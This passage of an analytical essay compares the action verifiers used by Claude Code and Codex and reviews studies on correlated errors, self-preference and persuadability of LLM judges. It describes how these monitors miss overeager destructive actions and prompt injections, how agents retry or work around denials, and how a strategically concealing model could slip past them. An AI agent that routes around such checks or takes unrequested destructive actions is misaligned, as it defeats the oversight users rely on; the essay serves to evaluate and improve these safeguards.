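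The agent receives the reason for a denial and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It may continue only by a materially safer route, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Anthropic's classifier now gives the agent less information, and in most sessions only the name of the rule it broke. A fuller explanation makes it easier to find a safe alternative, but would also help an agent that was trying to get around the denial.

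*Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a blog post about Codex's public code, describes a change on 16 April that replaced the reviewer's fixed model name, gpt-5.4, with the label "codex-auto-review". Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the underlying model was GPT-5.4 Thinking with reasoning set to low. In their tests, more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

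They illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and nobody reviewed them
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7
- after 4 of the 7 denials, the agent carried on by a safer route
- after the other 3, it stopped and asked the user

With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review cut that to 3, the basis for the company's claim of roughly 200 times fewer interruptions. Part of the reduction came from the sandbox, which had already handled 93% of the actions. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's limits before trying to make the reviewer more lenient.

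Codex reviews only actions that the sandbox doesn't permit, while Claude Code sends most shell commands to the classifier, wherever they act. For example, Codex lets an agent delete a user's notes from the project folder without review, because the sandbox permits changes there. Claude Code's classifier would usually review that command, and it is instructed to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. But this protection depends on the classifier judging the command correctly, whereas the sandbox blocks network access regardless of the command's purpose.

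### How often OpenAI's reviewer is wrong

Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% are false rejections if the users were right. If some users approved requests without reading them, a few of the rejections may have been correct.

The reviewer's reported recall, the share of dangerous actions it denied, was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections. The overeager actions covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

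The second figure covers only three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets, and uploading files to outside servers. A footnote gives 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. The headline figure therefore leaves out the kind of harm in the branch case. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly let those cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The test may have labelled some harmless actions as dangerous, but judging the labels after seeing the verdicts makes it easy to excuse real misses. The footnote doesn't separate mislabelled actions from real misses.

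They also report 96.1% on the hard part of the MonitoringBench test. A session counts as a success if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. This measure is more generous than the other two, because a gate needs to stop the harmful action itself, ideally before the damage begins.

### What each verifier may read

| | Anthropic's classifier | OpenAI's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
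| Proposed action | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| What the tools returned | No | Relevant parts |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

The left-hand column describes the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in tool results.

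Anthropic tested other inputs for the classifier before choosing this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging overeager actions, possibly because a shorter record is easier to read. It had the fewest misses when shown only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see the user's requests.

Leaving out tool results can deprive the classifier of information it needs to judge an action. Suppose the agent cancels a computing job called abc123, a name the user never mentioned. The classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name by querying the cluster or made it up. The same problem arises when an agent stores a folder's location in a variable and then deletes whatever the variable points to. If the location came from an earlier command's output, the classifier can't determine what would be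 deleted, so Anthropic has it block the command until the agent writes out the location in full or the user names it.

OpenAI's reviewer could check such things directly. In the branch case, it could read the list of branches the agent retrieved and see which ones the pattern matched. It could also see whether the agent had told the user about the plan, and whether the user had replied. But it reads text the agent wrote and text that may have come from an attacker, and either could sway its verdict. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the extra text can do harm even without an attack. However, that experiment used Anthropic's own classifier and test cases, and OpenAI's reviewer may handle the extra text better.

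Neither verifier reads the hidden reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. If an agent planned something harmful but each of its actions looked ordinary, neither verifier would have a reason to reject them. Anthropic regards reading the reasoning as a complementary check that would catch such a plan, while the classifier can catch a bad action even if the agent has concealed its reasoning.

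### When the agent keeps trying

An agent can try again after a denial. As with repeated wrong answers, each attempt is another chance for the verifier to miss a bad action, so both companies limit repeated denials.

Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. The second limit catches agents that mix denied requests with harmless ones, because any outcome other than a denial resets the first count. Users who think a denial was wrong can select the action from a list and approve a single retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, along with the user's approval, and the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

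In March, Claude Code stopped the agent after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session and turned to the user. If the agent was running unattended, Claude Code ended the run. The limits are the same today, and in an interactive session the user starts getting prompts again when the agent reaches one. In unattended runs that can't ask for permission, however, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false rejections, but it also means the limit no longer stops a persistent agent when nobody is watching.

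### Can the two be ranked?

Anthropic's miss rate of 17% on overeager actions can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 9.7%, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, OpenAI's were synthetic, and the published results don't show which set was harder.

The false rejection rates have different denominators. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of all tool calls, while OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, which are riskier than the average action. As a share of all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, the 7 denials come to 0.07%. OpenAI's rate is therefore either about twice Anthropic's or about a sixth of it, depending on the denominator.

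Each company also designed its own test and decided for itself what counted as dangerous. Both have changed their systems since, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic's announcement in August. A fair comparison would run the same cases through current versions of both. Anthropic has since commissioned such a test, but only for prompt injection.

### Is a model verifier a security boundary?

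When auto mode came out, Willison wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted his agents to run in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections.

Randomness is only part of the problem, because a classifier that missed the same 17% of dangerous actions every time would be no safer. A sandbox provides a guarantee about every command, including ones that nobody thought to test. For example, if a computer has no network access, no command can delete a branch on a remote server. A classifier's miss rate is an average over a set of cases, and an attacker can look for cases that the classifier misses much more often.

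Willison also described a risk that a better classifier might not fix. The default rules let the agent install the software packages that a project lists as its requirements. If the list doesn't fix the version of each package and an attacker publishes a poisoned update, the agent installs it with a normal command, so a verifier that reads only the command can't detect the attack. He noted that such an attack had hit LiteLLM, a widely used package, that same morning.

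By August, Willison had partly changed his mind. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier works better than asking people to approve actions every few steps. But he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's latest test, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. He still preferred to keep data and tools that could do harm out of the agent's reach.

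Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations, and it recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers inside OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. They add that the system doesn't defend against a model that is strategically hiding its aims, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

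The main disagreement is over how much inconvenience users will tolerate. Anthropic argues that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. An imperfect verifier is clearly better than nothing for a user who would otherwise give up on the sandbox and turn off permission prompts. The case for a verifier is much weaker for a user who would have kept the sandbox.

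A sandbox and a reviewer model can also work together, as they do in Codex. Claude Code users can combine auto mode with an optional sandbox for shell commands. But in Codex, commands that the reviewer approves run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't prevent a branch deletion that the reviewer wrongly approves.

For actions that must never happen, Anthropic tells administrators to write a fixed rule that blocks the action before the classifier runs. Adding the same prohibition to the classifier's instructions is weaker, because an exception written by an individual developer can override it. Fixed rules can still miss an action, because they match the text of a command and the agent may write the command another way. A team that must not lose its remote branches would do better to protect them on the server, which can block a deletion even if the classifier approved it.

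## How often do two models make the same mistake?

Suppose a program runs two verifiers on every command and lets a command through only if both accept it. Each verifier, tested alone, misses 20% of dangerous commands. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 20% of 20%, which is 4%. But the two may miss mostly the same commands. If each verifier misses a share *p* of dangerous items, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

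share that both miss = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

The correlation is 0 if a miss by one verifier tells us nothing about whether the other will miss too, and 1 if they always miss the same items. Rearranging the formula shows that the second verifier catches (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of the dangerous items that the first let through. With *p* = 20%, that gives:

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Second verifier catches, out of what the first missed |
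|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At *r* = 0.5, the second check catches only half as many of the first check's misses as its own miss rate would suggest. A team that tests each verifier separately will measure the same 20% miss rate in every row, so it has to run both on the same dangerous items to find out which row applies.

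The formula also applies to a generator and its verifier if *p* is the share of questions that each would get wrong alone. If *p* is 20% and *r* is 0.5, the verifier would also get wrong 60% of the questions that the generator got wrong.

### The same problem in ordinary software

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed making programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. This only works well if the versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in the 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs.

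Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. Programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Voting could still have improved reliability, but by much less than the usual calculation, which assumes independence, would suggest.

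Language models have more in common than those students did. They learn from overlapping text, and their developers train them in similar ways.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they kept only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option.

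| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance on both datasets. The third dataset had no fixed answers. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones for a quarter of the CV-job pairings. The models tended to be too generous or too harsh about the same candidates. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

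The leaderboard measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The *r* in the formula also depends on how often both are wrong. A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers will accept a wrong answer only if it arrives at the same one. Suppose it fails on half of the questions that the generator got wrong. If each question has three wrong options and the models' wrong answers match only by chance, the verifier would accept about 17% of the generator's wrong answers. At the 60% agreement measured on Helm, it would accept 30%.

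Kim and colleagues also found that two models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy also mattered, and on Helm it mattered far more than the company did. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. So choosing a verifier from another company makes errors slightly more independent, but choosing two very accurate models makes them less independent.

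A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

These are leaderboard models from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern holds in newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench test, the three models were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68).

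With *p* = 8% and *r* = 0.56, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 4.8% of pairs for two of these models, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured joint errors at 7.7 times the independent rate, which is consistent with this estimate. When one of these models is wrong, another from a rival company is also wrong about 60% of the time. Across all six frontier models in the study, the correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

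Pairings of a frontier model with a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, though the small models were right only 66% of the time. By a version of the formula that allows for different error rates, a typical frontier model and a typical small one fail together on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with about 5.5% for two typical frontier models. A less accurate verifier can therefore remove as many errors as a more accurate one if its mistakes overlap less with the first model's. But a verifier that is wrong a third of the time would also block many harmless actions if it were used as a gate.

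### What a panel of judges is worth

If two correlated checks are worth less than two, the same goes for nine. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation (*r*) of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

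All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best model scored 84.2%, because the weaker models outvoted the best one.

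Some of this overlap could be due to difficulty, since all models make more mistakes on hard items. To check, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about each item. This breaks any other link between the models. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the overlap.

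A more serious doubt is whether the answer keys are right. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of those annotators, and deliberately drew a third of the items from those that had divided them most. When a panel of models unanimously disagrees with a narrow majority, the models may not be making a mistake. Wrong answer keys can also make the errors of any highly accurate models look correlated. As a made-up example, suppose 3% of a test's answers are wrong and two models err independently on 5% of items. Both models will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled 3%, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.33 between their recorded errors.

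Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But their models were small and made many errors of their own, so a few bad labels would matter less. For frontier models that are wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 may well be too high. I still expect the true correlation to be well above zero, because so many other datasets also show a positive correlation.

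An average across models can also hide a group that tends to make the same mistakes. On 319 pairs where the majority of ten judges built from small models was wrong, removing one group of judges with closely correlated errors made the majority right in 104. To use this, a team would first have to identify that group, which again requires a set of items with trusted answers.

### Does a verifier favour answers like its own?

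Language models rate their own writing highly, a tendency called *self-preference*. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether using a different model as the judge is enough to fix this.

They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are both accurate. Theirs, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

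similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and will pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it counts two models that narrowly prefer different options as nearly alike. Comparing only their top choices would miss this similarity.

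Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others to 8,707 exam-style questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Accurate models tend to be similar to each other, so accuracy explains some of this, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, 51% to 41%.

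A judge with no answer key will tend to pass any wrong answer that it would have given itself, so shared errors alone could produce this apparent favouritism, without any bias towards a familiar style. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Models weaker than the judge got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company, and models stronger than the judge got scores that were too low.

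Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. They had to use multiple-choice questions to measure this, and they don't claim to know the cause. If the trend continues, verifiers will get better at checking answers but add less when the model they check is from the same generation.

### Lenient to everyone, or only to itself?

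A verifier that accepts most of its own wrong answers might accept most wrong answers from any model, or it might be more lenient toward its own. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Verification Mirage* to distinguish these possibilities. Six open-weight models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, and on average accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

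Next, each of the six models judged the wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Some verifiers are lenient with every generator, and some generators make mistakes that any verifier could easily miss. Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates both effects, then measures the remaining effect of using the same model as verifier and generator.

The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. If a verifier accepts half of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts about 70% of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%.

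To test whether seeing the proposed answer had swayed the verifier, Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the model solve the question again from scratch. In 79.0% of cases, it made the same error or a compatible one. Hiding the generator's answer therefore removes one source of bias, but most of the errors remain because the model misreads the image the same way again.

Asking a narrower question worked better. The model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, and wherever the two answers differed, it turned the difference into one check on the image. If one answer said "left lung" and the other "right lung", the check might be which side the shadow is on. In a new call, the model then checked only that detail in the image, without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted and overturned 12.1% of the right ones. Although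 the method missed most of the errors, it shows that a model can find some of its own mistakes when it has something specific to look for.

Feeding the verdicts back to the generator over five rounds of review and revision corrected only 1.5–5.9% of initially wrong answers. Between 67% and 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still accepted.

All six models are small, and all the questions are about medical images, where answers seem unusually hard to verify. In a side comparison, false acceptance was 22–34 points higher on medical image questions than on general ones. The odds ratios therefore don't apply to a large model reading shell commands, but a company could run the same experiment on its own agent and verifier.

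### Four kinds of independence

A verifier can be independent of the generator in several ways, and most products combine them, so it is hard to tell which ones help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four:

- *context*: the verifier doesn't see the conversation that produced the work
- *time*: it reviews the work once, with no memory of an earlier review
- *structure*: it isn't in a subordinate role to the generator
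- *model*: it is a different model

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Reviewers then listed the errors they found. Their F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | F1 | Significantly different from the fresh session? |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | 28.6% | |
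| Same model, same conversation | 27.1% | No |
| Same model, same conversation, second review | 21.7% | Yes, worse |
| Same model as a sub-agent, given the original request | 23.8% | No |
| GPT-5.4, given the original request | 32.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the original request | 24.0% | No |

Only the repeated review made a measurable difference, and it made things worse. The best different model scored highest, but with 30 pieces of work the gap could easily be chance. A cheap different model did no better than the generator's own model. The sub-agent result is weak evidence about the effect of subordination, because the sub-agent also got the original request and the reviewer in the fresh session did not.

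The effect of using a different model was clearer when Song combined two reviews. A Claude review from a fresh session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, significantly more than the 42.7% found by two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

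These counts also give an estimate of *r*. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses were independent, the two models would have had about 54 misses in common, but they had 65. The correlation is therefore about 0.31, somewhat lower than most of the figures for multiple judges above.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. Song is the only author, and he threw out one run after an audit of the records showed that its findings appeared word for word inside the script that wrote the files. An automatic matcher scored the reviews by line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked its scores by hand. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the headline comparison depends heavily on which run it uses. The study also had reviewers search for errors, while a verifier used as a gate has to judge a single action.

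Claude Code and Codex both pair the agent with a verifier from the same company. Anthropic's 17% miss rate reflects any blind spots the two models share, because the test used real actions by its own agent. OpenAI's 9.7% may not, because its test used synthetic actions, which may not reproduce the mistakes its agent makes.

### Errors that don't overlap

A recent study, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict all this. The researchers had models check whether long research reports and coding sessions met specific written requirements, using 2,458 cases labelled by human annotators. Three of the leading verifiers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, shared on average 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low and conclude that strong verifiers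 are not interchangeable.

An overlap of 16.1% is higher than it sounds, because two accurate models make few errors and independent errors would rarely coincide. If overlap is measured in the usual way, as the errors both models make as a percentage of all the errors either makes, two models that are each wrong about 7% of the time (roughly the average here for research reports) would share only about 4% of their errors by chance. An overlap of 16.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between the models' errors, and the coding figure to about 0.24. By the same measure of overlap, the three judges that Hossain and colleagues tested would share about 43% of their errors.

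Both studies found that frontier models err together more often than chance would predict, but they differ on how much more often. The tasks may explain part of the gap. Whether a reply meets a requirement such as "the assistant must not quote its hidden instructions" is fairly clear-cut, and annotators spent about 500 hours on the labels. Which of two replies is better is often a matter of taste, and models with similar training may share preferences that differ from the answer key.

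The verifiers made two main kinds of error on these requirements. In *partial satisfaction*, the verifier finds some evidence that the work meets a requirement and treats it as enough. In one case, an assistant was required not to reveal its secret internal rules. It correctly refused to reveal a password-like key but cited one of those rules as its reason, and the verifier passed it because it had refused. In *requirement expansion*, the verifier adds a condition that nobody asked for, such as a particular wording, and fails work that meets the actual requirement.

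When a verifier acts as a gate, partial satisfaction leads to false acceptances and requirement expansion leads to false rejections. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as mandatory, while the other two models were more permissive. A strict verifier and a lenient one will share few errors because they err in opposite directions. This helps somewhat if both must accept an action, since the strict one catches some of the errors the lenient one misses. But safety depends on the overlap among false acceptances alone, which can be larger than an average over all errors suggests.

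Which model was strict also depended on the task. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A team that picks two verifiers because they differ on one kind of work would have to test them again on another.

### Can repeated checks make failure vanishingly rare?

If checks were independent, a designer could make failure as rare as desired by adding more of them. Watts and Sokol presented a method based on this idea in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, at a workshop in August 2026. A generator writes an answer, and *n* copies of a checker vote on it. The copies use the same model and instructions and differ only in the randomness of their output. If at least *k* approve, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, the generator writes a new one.

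Their simpler calculation assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of getting each vote. They tried it on a model that often gave in when a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The model ended up wrong 62% of the time, and checkers approved 21% of its wrong answers and 73% of its right ones. From these figures, the calculation predicts that the failure rate falls tenfold each time the cost rises by 3.8 times the price of one unchecked answer. Reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost only about 50 times as much as no checking.

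That prediction depends on the checkers' votes being independent once we know whether the answer is wrong. They probably aren't, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. In a made-up set of 100 answers, 80 are right and get 80% of the votes, 18 are obviously wrong and get 10%, and 2 are convincingly wrong and get 90%. The average approval rate for wrong answers is 18%. If every wrong answer had that rate, requiring a majority of 21 votes would let through about one wrong answer in every 10,000 accepted. But the 2 convincing ones nearly always pass, so about 2.4% of accepted answers are wrong, and even a thousand votes would not lower that figure.

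Raising the threshold above 80% makes things worse here because the convincing wrong answers then survive more often than the right ones. Watts and Sokol's proof excludes this case by assumption, since failure falls exponentially only if the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous.

Their second calculation gives each sampled answer its own approval rate. On the mathematics problem, a tenfold improvement then costs 9.9 times as much as an unchecked answer, instead of 3.8 times, and reaching one failure in a trillion costs 109 times as much. This calculation is more realistic, but it still extrapolates from 100 sampled answers to a failure rate of one in a trillion. A sample that small is unlikely to include a rare wrong answer that the checker always approves.

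Watts and Sokol also ran the system with six checkers until it had approved 1,000 answers on each of two tasks. On the mathematics problem, 15.6% of approved answers were wrong, close to both predictions (15.5% and 17.2%). On the second task, where a customer service chatbot had to keep a password secret, 3.2% of approved replies leaked some information, compared with predictions of 2.2% and 4.2%.

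The details of the password result suggest that the simpler calculation failed, even though the overall result appears to support it. The system correctly rejected 136 bad replies, wrongly rejected one good reply, and approved 32 bad ones, so the chatbot wrote 168 bad replies in total. The checkers therefore passed 19% of the bad replies, whereas independent votes should have passed about 8%. The overall failure rate stayed low only because the chatbot gave the password away less often than in the earlier sample. I calculated the 8% with a threshold of three approvals because the paper's predictions match three, although it gives the threshold as four. With a threshold of four, independent votes should have passed about 1%.

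Peng and colleagues tested repeated votes more directly by having the same model judge the same requirement several times and taking the majority. Accuracy improved over the first three to five votes and then levelled off. The early votes average out the randomness in the model's output, leaving the mistakes it makes nearly every time. Repeated reviews in sequence, as in the theoretical model of verifier cascades, have the same limit. Votes from different models can reduce the remaining errors, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

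## Why do verifiers accept convincing wrong answers?

A verifier that shares a blind spot with the generator can't detect the mistakes that blind spot causes. But a verifier can also accept a wrong answer it could have caught, because it followed the generator's argument instead of checking the claim.

Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a driver who travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. It writes that both legs are the same length, so they count equally, and the average is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h. A verifier that follows this reasoning can confirm that the legs are equally long and that half of 90 is 45, and accept the answer. The false step is "so they count equally", because the slow leg takes twice as long. A verifier that solves the problem before seeing the answer gets two hours out and one hour back, which is 120 km in three hours, or 40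 km/h, and the disagreement gives it a reason to look for the mistake.

*C2-Faith* (2026) altered single steps in chains of reasoning and examined how OpenAI's o4-mini explained its judgments of them. The model used phrases such as "does not follow" when it caught a false step, but tended to write that the step "directly follows" when it missed one. The steps it missed more often had procedural wording, while those it caught more often contained fractions, roots and sums that it could check.

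### The same answer, with and without an explanation

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the explanation alone. Fourteen models judged answers to 180 questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. The image, question and answer stayed the same while the accompanying text changed.

| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
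|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Argument written to persuade | 70.1% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges readier to accept everything, right or wrong. That is what lowering the acceptance threshold τ would do. To check whether the judges had also become better or worse at telling right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the curve below it, then

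- discrimination = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)
- threshold = ½ [*z*(share of wrong answers rejected) + *z*(share of right answers rejected)]

For the averages in the table, step-by-step reasoning lowers the threshold from −0.46 to −0.88 but raises discrimination only from 0.54 to 0.63. When Cai and colleagues analyzed each judge separately, they found a clear fall in the threshold and no clear change in discrimination. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a team that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the share of wrong answers its verifier missed had risen by 13 points.

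To persuade the judges, an explanation has to support the particular answer. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Deliberately persuasive arguments, which used 41 techniques including threats, worked no better on average than a plain justification.

These judges could answer only about half of the questions themselves, which explains some of the wrong answers they accepted. A separate set of 70 easy questions comes closer to isolating the effect of the argument. The judges answered 93% of these correctly and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers given without an explanation. They rejected 77% when a persuasive argument was attached. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all the easy questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6 points when the argument was added.

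Adding explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by an average of about 20 points among the open models, much more than among the commercial ones. On the main questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations, though Luna rejected fewer on another set of images.

### Agreeing with what an agent did

Verifiers can accept wrong answers even when they don't see the generator's prose. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge about 1,300 records of agents using websites and desktop software. The verifiers saw the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, but none of the text the agent wrote. They still approved many failed runs, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call *agreement bias*.

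In one case, a user asked for the cheapest product of some kind. The agent bought the first search result without sorting by price, and the verifier wrote a justification for this. In another, the agent gave an answer that nothing in the record supported, and the verifier approved it.

As a remedy, Andrade and colleagues propose splitting the judgment into two calls. In the first, the model receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run should look like. In the second, it receives that description and the full record, and gives a verdict. For the shopping task, the model would list comparing prices as a requirement before it saw an agent fail to do so.

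| Verifier | Failed runs endorsed, usual method | Failed runs endorsed, two steps | Successful runs accepted, usual method | Successful runs accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 49% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

With the two-step method, all 14 verifiers tested caught more failures, but 13 of them also accepted fewer successful runs. Some of those extra rejections may be correct, because the benchmark labels runs with scripts that count buying the first search result as a success if it happens to be the cheapest. A gate using the two-step method would still stop more runs that satisfy the scripts.

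The misses also made the verifier nearly useless as a supervisor. An agent working alone completed 45% of web tasks. It completed 46% with an ordinary verifier commenting on its work, and 54% with the two-step verifier. The ordinary verifier raised token use to 1.5 times that of the agent alone, and the two-step verifier raised it to 2.2 times.

Asking the same verifier several times and taking the majority verdict barely changed the results. On the failed web runs, a single sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time on average, and voting only makes the more likely verdict win more often. Voting can work better in mathematics. *Heimdall* (2025) trained a verifier for contest problems, and majority voting reduced both its misses and its false rejections.

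GPT-5, the strongest verifier in the table, was also the least lenient, and it dates from August 2025, so newer models may well do better. But the bias was worse with stronger agents, and agents have improved too. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar bias towards acceptance in verifiers of mathematics and other problems with known answers. When several verifiers disagreed about an answer, the answer was usually wrong.

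### When research confirms the wrong answer

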